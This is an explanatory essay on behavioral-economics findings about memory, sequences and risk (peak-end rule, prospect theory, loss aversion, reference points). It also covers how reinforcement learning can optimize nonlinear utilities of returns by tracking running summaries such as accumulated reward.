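Kahneman and colleagues explain the result by the peak-end rule, in which people judge a past episode by roughly the average of its worst moment and its last, and neglect how long it lasted. In an earlier experiment, people read discomfort ratings that someone had supposedly given every five minutes. They judged the series 2, 5, 8, 4 to be less unpleasant than 2, 5, 8. The extra rating raises the sum from 15 to 19 but lowers the average of the peak and final ratings from 8 to 6.

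Colonoscopy patients also neglect duration. Redelmeier and Kahneman (1996) studied procedures that lasted from 4 to 69 minutes and found that patients did not remember the long ones as particularly bad. *Memories of colonoscopy* (Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman, 2003) reports a randomized trial with 682 outpatients. For half of them, the doctor let the tip of the instrument rest in the rectum for up to three minutes before removing it. These patients rated the pain of the final minutes at 1.7 out of 10, against 2.5 in the other group, and later rated the discomfort of the whole procedure at 4.4, against 4.9.

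The effect on behavior was weaker. Over about five years, 53% of the patients with the gentler ending returned for another colonoscopy, compared with 48% of the others. Chance could easily produce that difference. After adjustment for medical history and findings, the odds of returning were 41% higher for patients with the gentler ending, but the confidence interval ran from 2% to 96%.

The trial is stronger evidence for duration neglect than for the peak-end rule. Remembered discomfort correlated at 0.56 with a patient's average pain, 0.44 with peak pain, 0.33 with final pain and only 0.10 with duration. Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues (2022), in *All's well that ends (and peaks) well*, combined 174 effect sizes and found a similar pattern. Peak and end together correlated at 0.58 with people's judgments, but the average predicted them about as well, and duration had essentially no effect.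 Back (2025) found that peak and end effects on judgments of well-being depended on whether the question was global or more specific.

These findings concern memory and probably do not reveal a considered preference for more pain. Kahneman and colleagues call the students' choice a mistake. They do not believe that a student offered a dry towel after 60 seconds would have preferred to keep his hand in the water. They are less sure what a doctor should do. Few patients would agree in advance to extra pain for the sake of a better memory, yet patients who had been through both versions would generally choose the longer one again. Training a pain-treatment program on ratings given afterward therefore gives it a different objective from training it on the sum of reports made during treatment.

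### Dinners, aunts and salaries

*Preferences for Sequences of Outcomes* (Loewenstein and Prelec, 1993) examined choices between sequences of future events, in which memory plays no part. The study asked 95 Harvard undergraduates about free dinners at a fancy French restaurant and a local Greek one. Of those who preferred the French restaurant, 80% wanted to go in one month rather than two. When they could have both dinners, a month apart, 57% put the French dinner second. A weighted sum fits the choice of the 80% only if the earlier month has more weight, but it fits the choice of the 57% only if that month has less.

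Timing had a similar effect on 48 museum visitors who had to schedule one weekend with an irritating aunt and another with friends. When the visits were a week apart, 90% put the aunt first, but only 52% did when the visits were six months apart. Loewenstein and Prelec conclude that people look for improvement when they see events as parts of one sequence, and are more impatient when they see them as separate.

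People can prefer outcomes that improve over time and still value them additively, because a sum can give later periods more weight. A better test is to add the same event to both options. In one such test, another 51 museum visitors planned dinners for five Saturdays, all at home except where the table shows otherwise.

| Plan | First Saturday | Third Saturday | Fifth Saturday | Share choosing it | Value in the model below |
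|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | French | Home | Home | 12% | 0.20 |
| B | Home | French | Home | 88% | 0.64 |
| C | French | Home | Lobster | 51% | 2.36 |
| D | Home | French | Lobster | 49% | 2.20 |

The lobster dinner adds the same amount to C and D, so anyone who values the Saturdays separately and prefers B to A must also prefer D to C. Since 88% chose B and 51% chose C, at least 39% of the visitors broke this rule. The empty Saturdays between the dinners also rule out an explanation based only on changes from one week to the next.

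Loewenstein and Prelec propose that people like improvement but also like good things to be spread out. Let $u_t$ be the utility of period $t$, and let $d_t$ be the amount by which the utility enjoyed so far falls short of an even spread of the same total. The value of a sequence is

$$V = \sum_t u_t + \beta \sum_t d_t + \sigma \sum_t |d_t|.$$

A positive $\beta$ favors sequences that put better outcomes later, and a negative $\sigma$ penalizes sequences that spread utility unevenly. The last column of the table uses utilities of 0 for home, 1 for French and 2 for lobster, with $\beta = 0.1$ and $\sigma = -0.3$ chosen for illustration. Plan B scores higher than A because it puts the only treat in the middle, and C scores higher than D because D leaves both treats until late.

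Frederick and Loewenstein (2008), in *Conflicting motives in evaluations of sequences*, showed that such results depend heavily on the question. They asked 100 people waiting for jury duty to distribute 30 massages, 30 movies and 30 severe headaches over eight years. Across the three tasks, 47% of the answers were roughly flat, 27% declined and 26% improved. A sum can explain a flat plan if each further massage in a year adds less value than the one before. The timing of massages was almost uncorrelated with the timing of headaches (0.03), so one discount factor per person would explain very little.

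In an older survey, 83% of respondents preferred a salary rising from \$23,000 to \$27,000 over the same salaries in reverse. Frederick and Loewenstein suggest that choosing between ready-made sequences draws attention to the trend, and that people may take a falling salary as a sign of further cuts. People can have the opposite preference for money without such associations. In a small classroom survey in *Better is worse, worse is better*, an overwhelming majority of students preferred getting 300 yuan in 26 weeks and 200 in 52 weeks to getting the smaller payment first.

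Although hypothetical, the dinner choices are better evidence of a considered preference than the cold-water choices. They give a designer a reason to let the value of one event depend on the others, but not to add a general bonus for improvement, because the preference for improvement appeared or disappeared depending on how the researchers asked.

### The gambles behind prospect theory

In *Prospect Theory* (1979), Kahneman and Tversky also relied on hypothetical choices, mostly by Israeli students and university faculty. Of 95 respondents, 80% preferred a sure 3,000 Israeli pounds, about a month's income for a typical family, to an 80% chance of 4,000. Yet 65% preferred a 20% chance of 4,000 to a 25% chance of 3,000. The second choice differs from the first only in that every chance of winning is divided by four, so the independence axiom requires the same preference in both. When the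 sums in the first choice were losses, 92% preferred an 80% chance of losing 4,000 to a sure loss of 3,000.

Another question concerned insurance that costs half as much as full insurance and covers a loss with probability one half. Someone with concave utility who finds full insurance barely worth its price should accept this offer, but 80% of 95 Stanford students refused it. People seem willing to pay more than twice as much to eliminate a risk as to halve it.

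A more recent international sample mostly gave the same answers as the students in the 1970s. In *Replicating patterns of prospect theory for decision under risk*, Ruggeri, Alí and colleagues (2020) put the original questions to 4,098 people in 19 countries, changing only the currencies and amounts. They replicated the results for 94% of the items and for 12 of the 13 contrasts into which Kahneman and Tversky had arranged the 20 choices. Some effects were weaker than in 1979, and their strength differed between countries.

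The replication confirms the direction of people's choices but not the numbers that algorithms use, which come from the smaller 1992 experiment. In that study, Tversky and Kahneman had 25 graduate students compare 56 gambles with a range of sure amounts over three sessions. Each student received \$25 regardless of the answers, so these choices were hypothetical too. People also violated independence when real money was at stake. In a separate study, 98 Stanford students chose between bets on a football game, and a tenth of them were paid according to one of their choices. The most common pair of choices, made by 46%, violated independence.

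Of the 25 students, 22 showed the pattern of risk seeking and risk aversion that the median parameters produce. But when students valued the same gamble in different sessions, their answers correlated at only 0.55 on average. Students who were more cautious with gains tended to be slightly bolder with losses, so a general taste for risk did not explain the differences between them.

Tversky and Kahneman call estimating such a model "problematic", because a poor fit may result from the chosen formula rather than the theory. Their medians don't describe any particular student. A program that uses them for everyone is optimizing for a composite person, whose preferences may differ between countries. Anlló, Bavard and colleagues conclude in *Comparing experience and description based economic preferences across 11 countries* that culture affects choices between described gambles more than it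 affects choices learned from experience. A designer can at least check whether the best policy stays the same when the parameters vary over a plausible range.

### Do decision weights depend on rank?

Cumulative prospect theory avoids dominated choices by making an outcome's weight depend on its rank among the possible outcomes. Abdellaoui (2002), in *A Genuine Rank-Dependent Generalization of the von Neumann-Morgenstern Expected Utility Theorem*, worked out what this assumption requires when all outcomes are gains. A person's choices need not satisfy independence, but they must respect stochastic dominance and compare changes in probability consistently. For example, if a person's choices in one pair of gambles show that raising a chance from 99% to 100% matters more to them than raising one from 10% to 11%, their choices in other pairs must not show the opposite.

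Bernheim and Sprenger (2020), in *On the Empirical Validity of Cumulative Prospect Theory*, tested rank dependence directly. Their subjects saw gambles with three prizes, $X$, $Y$ and $Z$, where $Y$ was larger than $Z$. The experimenters raised $Y$ a little and measured how far $Z$ could fall before the subject was indifferent between the original gamble and the changed one. They then moved $X$ from above $Y$ to below it and measured again.

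Suppose the prizes $X$, $Y$ and $Z$ have probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. When $X$ is the best prize and $Z$ the worst, the weight of $Y$ is $w_+(0.7) - w_+(0.4) = 0.164$ under the 1992 parameters. When $X$ falls between the other two, $Y$ is the best prize and its weight is $w_+(0.3) = 0.318$. The weight of $Z$ is 0.466 in both cases. The acceptable cut in $Z$ should therefore almost double, but Bernheim and Sprenger found hardly any change. Their measurements also ruled out a nearly linear weighting function, which could otherwise have explained this result.

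Abdellaoui, Li, Wakker and Wu replied in the same year that the procedure had captured rules of thumb rather than preferences. They added that earlier experiments had run the same tests in ways that avoid such rules and had confirmed rank dependence. Bernheim and Sprenger, with Royer, reported in 2022 that their result held up under other procedures, and the dispute remains unresolved.

This matters for reinforcement learning because the 1992 parameters were estimated from gambles with at most two outcomes, while the return of a long episode may have thousands, and rank then determines nearly all of the weights. The 1979 formula is not a solution, because it recommends dominated gambles. Bernheim and Sprenger looked for the dominance violations it predicts and did not find them either. The cumulative formula remains the safer objective for a designer, but its coherence is a better reason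 to use it than its accuracy in describing how people choose when there are many outcomes.

### Rare events learned by trial and error

In all of these experiments, people read the probabilities. Hertwig, Barron, Weber and Erev (2004), in *Decisions from Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, let some people learn them instead by pressing buttons and watching the payoffs. One choice was between 3 points for sure and an 80% chance of 4. The gamble was chosen by 36% of those who read the odds and 88% of those who learned them by pressing buttons. People who read the odds gave much more weight to the gamble's less common result, getting nothing.

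Small samples explain part of this gap, since someone who tries an option ten times has a 35% chance of never seeing an event with a 10% probability. But Ungemach, Chater and Stewart (2009) still found a gap when people saw every outcome in its true proportion, so small samples do not explain all of it.

The 1992 curve therefore describes people who have been told the odds. It gives a 1% chance of a loss a weight of about 4%. Commuters who use a junction every day may give a rare delay there less weight than its true probability. If so, a traffic program that applied the curve would represent their preferences less accurately than one that used the true probabilities. The curve is better suited to a patient who reads the odds of side effects from a list.

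### The same pattern without risk

Oprea (2024), in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity*, argued that prospect theory's patterns largely reflect the difficulty of combining several numbers into one value, rather than attitudes to risk. Participants valued lotteries, such as a 10% chance of \$25, and riskless "mirrors" of them, such as 10% of \$25 for certain. The mirror is worth exactly \$2.50, so attitudes to risk cannot affect its value. Yet people overvalued and undervalued mirrors in much the same way as lotteries, and showed loss aversion for them too.

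Banki and colleagues (2025), in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity: Comment*, reanalyzed the data and blamed the resemblance on a confusing design. It came from the 75% of participants who made errors on comprehension questions. These participants chose dominated options 5 to 10 times as often as participants in earlier studies. In a revised version of the comment, the participants who probably understood the task valued mirrors at their expected value and lotteries as prospect theory predicts.

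In a detailed response, Oprea objects that the critics refute some claims the paper never made, and stands by the conclusion that complexity influences how people value lotteries. In a shorter reply, Oprea adds that the paper does not reject prospect theory. The theory describes people's choices, and economists have long disagreed about what explains them.

The reanalysis makes it hard to attribute the whole pattern to bad arithmetic, since people who valued the mirrors correctly still gave distorted values for the lotteries. But that group is a quarter of the sample and may be unusual in other ways, and for everyone else it remains hard to tell a preference from a calculation error. Showing that the parameters fit people's choices doesn't separate the two, because both can produce the same choice. Whether a program should copy the pattern depends on which it is, and the same problem arises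 when programs infer values from choices.

### How much losses count

The 1992 experiment suggests that a single coefficient for loss aversion is too simple. Students were told how much they could lose on a 50-50 bet and named the gain that would make the bet acceptable. The median answer was 2.44 times the loss for a \$25 loss and 1.87 times for a \$150 loss. The fitted formula uses the same exponent for gains and losses, so it gives a ratio of 2.74 at every stake.

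Gal and Rucker (2018) argue in *The Loss of Loss Aversion* that the evidence does not support a general tendency for losses to outweigh gains. Walasek and Stewart (2015) made loss aversion disappear by changing the range of gains and losses in the gambles they showed people. People appeared loss averse when the largest possible gain was twice the largest possible loss, as in many earlier experiments. They did not when the two were equal, and the effect reversed when the largest loss was greater. The loss-aversion coefficient therefore depends partly on the other amounts a person can compare a loss with.

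Averages over many studies still show loss aversion. Brown, Imai, Vieider and Camerer (2024) found a mean coefficient of about 1.96 across 607 estimates. Replacing the 1992 value of 2.25 with this mean, and keeping the other parameters the same, lowers the gain needed to balance an even chance of losing 100 from 274 to 234. A program using the 1992 value would therefore reject gambles with prizes between those amounts that a program using the mean would accept. The effect of the range of outcomes is more worrying for a designer, because the range in a learning environment may be quite different from the range in the gambles that produced the estimate.

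### What sets the reference point

Loss aversion requires a reference point that separates losses from gains. Tversky and Kahneman showed how much this point matters by adding a constant to every outcome. Students first considered an even chance of losing 20 or gaining 50. When the possible loss grew by 30, to 50, the median student wanted the possible gain to rise by 62, from 50 to 112, to compensate. The experimenters then added 70 to every outcome, so that all were gains. When the smaller gain fell by 30, from 50 to 20, the median student wanted the larger gain to rise by only 29, from 120 to 149.

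In an episode of fixed length, adding the same constant to every return doesn't change which policy is best under an additive objective, but it can under prospect theory unless the reference point moves by the same amount. A designer who shifts rewards for convenience and leaves the reference point at zero therefore changes the preferences that the objective represents.

The experiments use zero because it stands for the subject's present position, and a running system often has no such obvious point. Beggs (2021), in *Reference Points and Learning*, describes the question of what determines reference points as open. An influential proposal by the economists Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin is that people compare outcomes with what they expected. Beggs studies people who form those expectations by trial and error. Take a single repeated gamble, and let $V$ be the current expectation and $x$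 the latest payoff. After each trial, $V$ moves by a small fraction of

$$\Phi(x - V), \qquad \Phi(\delta) = \begin{cases} c\,\delta & \text{if } \delta > 0 \\ b\,\delta & \text{if } \delta < 0 \end{cases} \qquad \text{with } b > c > 0,$$

so disappointments change it more than pleasant surprises of the same size. If the gamble pays 0 or 100 with equal chances, $V$ settles where the two pulls balance, $c(100 - V) = bV$. With $b = 2.25c$ it settles at about 31, well below the average of 50. Beggs cites brain-imaging work by Niv and colleagues (2012) in which a rule of this form fitted the data better than the ordinary one. If people do learn reference points this way, two users with different histories can see the same outcome as a gain and as a loss, and a fixed reference point will be wrong for at least one of them.

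The value people place on outcomes also depends on whether they judge them together or separately. With the 1992 parameters, a single loss of 75 has a value of −100.5, while separate losses of 25 and 50 add up to −108.6, so people should prefer to take their losses together. Loewenstein and Prelec report that Thaler and Johnson (1990) found the opposite, with people expecting to be less unhappy if some time passed between two losses. An objective that applies the value curve once to an episode's total gives both cases the same value, and one that applies it to each loss separately wrongly ranks the single loss higher.

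## Utility of a whole trajectory, computed with a running summary

If a designer applies the value curve once, to an episode's total return $G$, and leaves the probabilities unchanged, the objective is to maximize $\mathbb{E}[u(G)]$, where $u$ is a curved utility function. The best action can then depend on rewards already collected, so the planner uses a reward-augmented state, which consists of the ordinary state and the reward accumulated so far.

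### Ahead or behind in the same state

Consider an episode with two steps. The first brings +1 or −1 with equal chances, whatever the learner does, and leads to the same state either way. In that state the learner chooses between a sure 0 and an even bet on +1 or −1. Let the reference point be 0, and let the utility function have an exponent of 0.5 and a loss factor of 2.25:

$$u(x) = \sqrt{x} \ \text{ for } x \ge 0, \qquad u(x) = -2.25\sqrt{-x} \ \text{ for } x < 0.$$

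| Total after the first step | Utility of the sure 0 | Expected utility of the bet | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 1 | 0.71 | Sure 0 |
| −1 | −2.25 | −1.59 | Bet |

A learner that is ahead should avoid risk, because a second unit of gain adds less utility than the first. When it is behind, it should take risks, because a second unit of loss lowers utility less than the first and a win would bring it back to zero. Loss aversion doesn't affect either decision, since the factor of 2.25 multiplies both options when the learner is behind and neither when it is ahead.

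A policy that depends only on the ordinary state must treat the two cases alike. Always taking the sure 0 has an expected utility of −0.63, always betting has −0.44, and randomizing gives something in between. A policy that also depends on the running total gets −0.30. All of these policies have an expected return of zero, so they are equally good under an additive objective.

Dynamic programming works again once the total is part of the state. Let $V_k(s, c)$ be the best expected utility from state $s$ with accumulated reward $c$ and $k$ steps to go. Then

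$$V_0(s, c) = u(c), \qquad V_k(s, c) = \max_a \sum_{s', r} p(s', r \mid s, a)\, V_{k-1}(s', c + r).$$

The utility function is applied only at the end, when the total is known. Each earlier step takes an ordinary average using the true probabilities. The plan is time-consistent because every decision maximizes the expected value of the same final utility. For example, a learner that bets after a loss is following the plan it would have made at the start.

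Keeping a running summary can add little computation. Under an additive objective, the process with 10 states, 4 actions and 20 steps needed 8,000 products of a probability and a value. If each action has a fixed reward of 0 or 1, the total can take only $k + 1$ values after $k$ steps, and tracking it raises the count to 84,000 products, which is still far fewer than the about $10^{32}$ possible sequences.

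Nicole Bäuerle and Ulrich Rieder developed this approach in 2014 for continuous, increasing utility functions. With discounting, a reward's effect on the total depends on when it arrives. Bäuerle and Rieder therefore add two numbers to the state, the discounted reward so far and the current discount $\gamma^t$, according to *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues, 2025).

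### Objectives that need no summary

Dynamic programming can optimize linear and exponential utilities of an undiscounted return without the running total. *Beyond Average Return in Markov Decision Processes* proves that it can optimize no other score this way, even among scores that are not expected utilities, as long as the score changes continuously with the distribution of returns. The proof derives two requirements from how dynamic programming works. The first is the independence axiom. The second, translation, is that adding the same amount to every outcome of two gambles must not reverse their order. Translation is required because past rewards add such an amount, and a planner that uses only the ordinary state has no access to it.

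The two-step example violates translation. At a total of 0, the sure 0 is better than the bet, which has an expected utility of −0.63. Subtracting 1 from every outcome makes the bet better.

Independence and continuity together leave only expected utilities, and translation then restricts their shape. For every shift $c$, the functions $u(x + c)$ and $u(x)$ must rank gambles alike, so they can differ only in zero point and unit:

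$$u(x + c) = a(c)\,u(x) + b(c).$$

If $u$ is smooth, differentiating with respect to $x$ gives $u'(x + c) = a(c)\,u'(x)$. A shift by $c$ multiplies the slope by the same factor $a(c)$ everywhere, and the only increasing functions with this property are straight lines and exponentials. With discounting, exponentials work only if the planner changes the exponent at every step.

The theorem also covers distributional reinforcement learning, which estimates the whole distribution of the return from each state instead of just the average. This is because even a planner with perfect distributions has to choose an action without knowing the past.

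Evaluating a fixed policy is easier than finding the best one, because a designer who has the policy's distribution of returns can compute any score from it. Suppose the computer approximates each distribution by $N$ equally weighted points, an episode has $H$ steps, and rewards vary over a range $\Delta$. For a utility function whose slope never exceeds $L$, the error is at most $L H^2 \Delta / (2N)$. With 20 steps, 1,000 points and $L = \Delta = 1$, the bound is 0.2. It does not cover the power curves of prospect theory, which are infinitely steep at the reference point.

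### A stock that carries the reference point

Ávila Pires and colleagues combine distributional methods with a running summary that they call the stock. After a reward $r$, the stock changes from $c$ to

$$c' = \frac{c + r}{\gamma}.$$

Dividing by $\gamma$ expresses past rewards in the units of the next step. At any time $t$, the stock plus the future return equals $\gamma^{-t}$ times the sum of the starting stock and the whole return. The planner therefore does not need to track time, as long as multiplying all outcomes by the same factor does not change the objective's ranking.

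The starting stock can represent the reference point. If the stock starts at −100, the final sum is positive only when the return exceeds 100. A designer who trains one policy on many starting stocks can use it for users with different reference points, or change the reference point later, without retraining.

For every combination of state $s$ and stock $c$, distributional value iteration stores an estimated distribution of the future return. In each round, for each action, it combines the reward with the stored distribution for the next state and stock. It scores the action by adding $c$ to every outcome and evaluating the result, then stores the return distribution of the action with the highest score. If the episode has $n$ steps, the policy is optimal after $n$ rounds. In discounted problems without a fixed end, the bound on how far the policy falls short of optimal is multiplied by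 $\gamma$ in each round.

The guarantees hold only if the score meets certain conditions. Indifference to mixtures means that if one set of distributions scores at least as well as another from every state and stock, it also does so when the starting point is random. Every expected utility meets this condition, but probability weighting violates it for the same reason that it violates independence. Indifference to $\gamma$ means that discounting all outcomes equally never reverses a ranking. If either condition fails, there are environments in which the planner goes wrong even if it starts from optimal distributions.

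Discounted problems without a fixed end also need a Lipschitz condition, which limits how fast the score can change as the distribution changes. Ávila Pires and colleagues do not know whether this exact condition is necessary, but they give an example of what can go wrong without it. Suppose any positive return has utility 1 and anything else has utility 0. A learner can take a reward of 1 now or wait. Waiting one step doesn't lower the utility, because the discounted reward will still be positive. The same is true at every later step, so the learner may wait forever and never collect the reward.

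A utility function with loss aversion alone, which is linear on each side of the reference point but steeper below it, meets all of these conditions. A power curve with an exponent of 0.88, which adds diminishing sensitivity, meets the first two. It meets the second because discounting the outcomes multiplies all utilities by $\gamma^{0.88}$, which would not hold if gains and losses had different exponents. But the curve is infinitely steep at the reference point, so it violates the Lipschitz condition. The guarantees therefore cover loss aversion in all these problems, but diminishing sensitivity only in episodes of limited length.

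The stock can even handle one kind of probability weighting. Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) is the average of the worst outcomes, for example the worst 10%. It multiplies the probabilities of those outcomes by ten and ignores the rest. CVaR violates indifference to mixtures, but for a worst share $\tau$ it equals

$$\max_{c_0} \Bigl( -c_0 + \tfrac{1}{\tau}\, \mathbb{E}\bigl[\min(c_0 + G,\, 0)\bigr] \Bigr).$$

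For each starting stock $c_0$, the expectation is an ordinary expected utility, which the planner can maximize. A search over starting stocks then finds the best one. Bäuerle and Jonathan Ott introduced the stock for this purpose in 2011.

### Experiments with the stock

Ávila Pires and colleagues built a neural-network learner called DηN on these ideas. In one group of tests it had to reach a target return, so its utility was the negative of the distance between its return and the target. In a small deterministic grid, with targets from −8 to 7, its average error was at most 0.15. In another grid with a discount factor of one half, it reached targets such as 0.25 by waiting until the discounted reward had shrunk to the right size.

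The harder test was the video game Pong, where the target was a discounted margin of victory or defeat. The results are averages over 12 training runs.

| Target | Average return | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.26 | 1.74 |
| 2 | 1.90 | 0.15 |
| 0 | −0.23 | 0.29 |
| −2 | −2.06 | 0.18 |
| −4 | −3.97 | 0.14 |

In each run, one trained network produced the whole range of scores, and only the starting stock differed. The researchers think the network missed the target of 4 because the training data contained too few useful examples of high scores.

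The results depended on two adjustments. Ávila Pires and colleagues cut the games from 30 minutes to 25 seconds, because with $\gamma = 0.997$ and 15 actions per second, a point scored after a minute changes the return by only 0.07. They also relabeled recorded moves with other stocks. The ball moves the same way whatever the stock, so one recorded move can serve as an example for any stock. They could not reproduce the results without this relabeling.

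In a CVaR test, the learner could leave a grid by a safe exit worth 1 or by one worth 3, which it could reach only through cells that gave a reward of −2 half the time. It chose the safe exit when $\tau$ was small and the risky one more often as $\tau$ grew. Sometimes, though, it earned nothing, which is a poor result for any $\tau$. Errors in its estimates had made all actions look equally good, so it moved at random. Meanwhile, repeated division by $\gamma$ made its stock so negative that no future reward could make up for it.

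None of these experiments used an S-shaped utility function. They show that a network can learn to act on its running total, but not how well it would learn to switch between avoiding risk and seeking it at a reference point.

### Paying the utility in installments

A designer can keep an existing learning algorithm and change the rewards. Without discounting, the new reward for a step is the change in utility, $u(c + r) - u(c)$, where $c$ is the running total before the step and $r$ is the original reward. Over a full trajectory, the new rewards add up to the total change in utility, and computing each one requires no history beyond the running total.

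In the two-step example, a learner at −1 that wins the bet raises its utility from −2.25 to 0, for a reward of 2.25. If it loses, its utility falls to −3.18, for a reward of −0.93. The average reward is +0.66, so an ordinary reward-maximizer takes the bet. At +1, the reward is 0.41 for winning and −1 for losing. The average is −0.29, which is worse than the 0 for playing safe, so the learner plays safe.

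Ávila Pires and colleagues show that rewards on the augmented state can reproduce an objective only if it is an expected utility and indifferent to $\gamma$. They also give an example of an objective that doesn't meet these conditions but that distributional value iteration can still optimize in undiscounted episodes of limited length. This objective is 1 if the return is certain not to be negative, and 0 otherwise. It violates the continuity axiom, as do the preferences of the person who would rather idle than accept any risk of a crash.

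*AETDICE* (Kim, Suh and colleagues, 2026) uses the installments for offline learning, in which a program learns from a fixed set of records without experimenting. A program for pain treatment might have to learn this way. Offline algorithms have to avoid actions that the records barely cover, and changing the rewards doesn't alter the part of the algorithm that does this. Giving the whole utility as a reward at the end would produce the same total, but installments give the learner feedback at every step.

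### When the total starts again

The designer chooses when the running total starts. If a traffic program's total restarts at noon, a loss from the morning remains, but if the total runs all day, a good afternoon can cancel that loss, and the program may take risks then to get back to its reference point.

Mertens, Alegre and colleagues (2026), in *It's a matter of timescale*, argue that one problem can need several timescales at once. In their example, three workers share three jobs that expose them to a toxic substance. The harm from one day's dose rises steeply at around 25 units, and the harm from a month's dose at around 400. Apart from random variation, the most toxic job gives the most skilled worker 17.5 units a day and the others 28 and 56. If the most skilled worker does it every day, no single day is dangerous, but the month's total is 525. To keep that worker below 400, another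 worker has to do the job on at least nine days and exceed the daily threshold each time.

The dose each worker has received so far is enough to weigh the day's harm against the month's, because both depend only on a single trajectory. Harm that depends on a worker's average over many months requires more information, because one month's record doesn't contain that average. Mertens and colleagues say that no existing method optimizes for all three timescales together. Kim and colleagues' method combines a utility for each episode with another for the average over episodes.

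### Maximum, minimum and other aggregations

In some problems the total is the wrong summary. A drug-discovery program may care only about the best compound it finds, and the slowest link limits the speed of a route through a network. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Recursive Reward Aggregation*, point out that a computer can calculate many such quantities one reward at a time, just like the discounted sum. For the discounted maximum, the recursion is

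$$\text{max}_\gamma(r_1, r_2, r_3, \ldots) = \max\bigl(r_1,\ \gamma\, \text{max}_\gamma(r_2, r_3, \ldots)\bigr).$$

If nothing is left to chance, the Bellman equation keeps its form, with a maximum in place of the plus sign:

$$v(s) = \max_a\, \max\bigl(r(s, a),\ \gamma\, v(s')\bigr).$$

For the undiscounted rewards 1, 3, 2, the calculation starts with the last reward, 2, then takes $\max(3, 2) = 3$ and finally $\max(1, 3) = 3$.

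The planner does not need to know the past here, because a future with a higher peak can never lead to a lower overall peak. Tang and colleagues note that a method published by Wei Cui and Wei Yu in 2023 relies on updates that preserve order in this way. The mean does not preserve order. Suppose a learner has received one reward of 0 and can finish with either a single reward of 5 or three rewards of 4. The first future has the higher mean on its own, but once the earlier 0 is included, the means are 2.5 and 3. A recursion for the mean evaluates a given policy correctly, but a planner that picks the future with the best mean at each state can choose wrongly.

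Chance makes the past matter even for the maximum. Suppose a learner can take a sure 4 or an even chance of 0 or 7. Starting afresh, the sure 4 is better, since the gamble averages 3.5. If the learner has already had a reward of 5, the sure 4 leaves its peak at 5, while the gamble gives an average peak of 6. The remedy is the same as for a utility of the return, with the highest reward so far in place of the total:

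$$V_k(s, m) = \max_a \sum_{s', r} p(s', r \mid s, a)\, V_{k-1}\bigl(s', \max(m, r)\bigr).$$

Tang and colleagues report that an early method, by Quah and Quek (2006), computed the maximum of the expected rewards instead of the expected maximum reward. If a reward of 3 is followed by an even chance of 0 or 6, the expected maximum is 4.5, but the maximum of the expected rewards is 3. Tang and colleagues' own framework handles randomness by passing whole distributions back through the recursion, but they leave open the question of when a search for the best policy using these distributions will converge.

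The table lists the running summaries for several undiscounted objectives. Tang and colleagues give the equivalent updates for all but the last, which applies the same idea to the peak-end rule.

| Objective | Running summary | Change after a reward or rating $r$ |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | Highest so far, $m$ | $m$ becomes $\max(m, r)$ |
| Range | Highest and lowest so far | Update each separately |
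| Mean | Count $n$ and total $s$ | Add 1 to $n$ and $r$ to $s$ |
| Variance | Count, total and sum of squares $q$ | Also add $r^2$ to $q$ |
| Peak-end | Worst pain so far and latest pain | Update the worst and replace the latest |

If a procedure's discomfort ratings so far are 2, 5 and 8, adding a period rated 4 changes the peak-end summary from (8, 8) to (8, 4) and lowers the remembered discomfort from 8 to 6. If the only rating so far is 2, adding the same period raises the remembered discomfort from 2 to 4. A program trained to minimize remembered discomfort would therefore prolong the first procedure, which was more painful, but not the second.

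Some preferences have no short summary. Tang and colleagues give the median as an example, because any earlier reward may turn out to be the middle one. Loewenstein and Prelec's model of dinners and weekends has a similar problem. Its penalty for uneven spreading compares every period with an even share of the final total, which isn't known until the end, so the learner would generally have to remember the whole sequence. The model's bonus for improvement can be calculated from two running numbers if the length of the plan is known.

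### Experiments with other aggregations

Tang and colleagues trained a simulated lunar lander on the same rewards, aggregated in several ways. The ordinary discounted sum produced a smooth descent. Maximizing the highest discounted reward led to violent thrusting and sometimes to crashes, while maximizing the lowest reward produced a cautious landing. When the objective was the sum minus the variance, the lander stayed in the air, because landing brings a large final reward and crashing a large final penalty, and either one raises the variance.

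They also tested a trading program on 11 stock-market sector indices, with data from 2006 to 2021. The objective was the Sharpe ratio, which is the mean return divided by the standard deviation of returns. Their method reached a ratio of 1.12 on the test data, compared with 0.48 for a method by Nägele and colleagues (2024), which sets the reward at each step to the change in the objective. An older approximation reached 0.29. Each figure is an average over only five training runs, with standard deviations of 0.92, 0.79 and 1.22, so the ranking could easily be due to chance.

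The lander results are more informative because the differences in behavior are large and easy to explain. They also show that an aggregation that seems cautious can produce a useless policy, so choosing an aggregation takes as much care as designing a reward.

### How fast the state grows

When rewards are not whole numbers, or when the designer discounts them, almost every trajectory has a different total. Peng, Tian and Fain (2025), in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Preferences*, therefore round the accumulated reward down to a multiple of some $\alpha$ after each step. With $d$ objectives, $T$ steps, $|S|$ states and $|A|$ actions, their algorithm takes time proportional to

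$$|S|^2\, |A| \left(\frac{T}{\alpha}\right)^{d}.$$

For 100 steps and $\alpha = 1$, the last factor is 100 with one objective, 10,000 with two and ten billion with five. Applying prospect theory to a single total therefore takes fairly little computation, but fairness among many users takes a lot because the state needs a separate total for each of them.

Peng and colleagues prove that the policy comes arbitrarily close to the optimum if $\alpha$ is small enough. The proof requires only that small changes in reward cause small changes in utility. It sets no limit on the slope, so the guarantee extends to power curves. Steep curves need finer rounding. With an exponent of 0.5, halving the permitted error requires a grid four times as fine. The method also handles problems without a fixed end, because the planner can stop once discounting makes later rewards negligible.

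In the experiments, a simulated taxi served several queues of passengers, and the score was the geometric mean of the rewards from the queues. With two queues, the algorithm scored 7.56 and the best of the other methods scored 6.41. With five, the scores were 2.31 and 1.18. A method that maximized a weighted sum scored zero throughout. But when the goal was to maximize the reward from the worst-served queue, a simpler method beat the algorithm with two queues, scoring 4.07 to its 3.00. The experiments used coarser rounding than the guarantee requires.

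### Rewards after training ends

An ordinary learner no longer needs rewards after training, because its policy depends only on the state. Vamplew and Foale (2026), in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment*, point out that a policy that also uses accumulated rewards must keep observing rewards to update its total, even if it has stopped learning. Researchers had overlooked this requirement because most studies measured performance only during learning.

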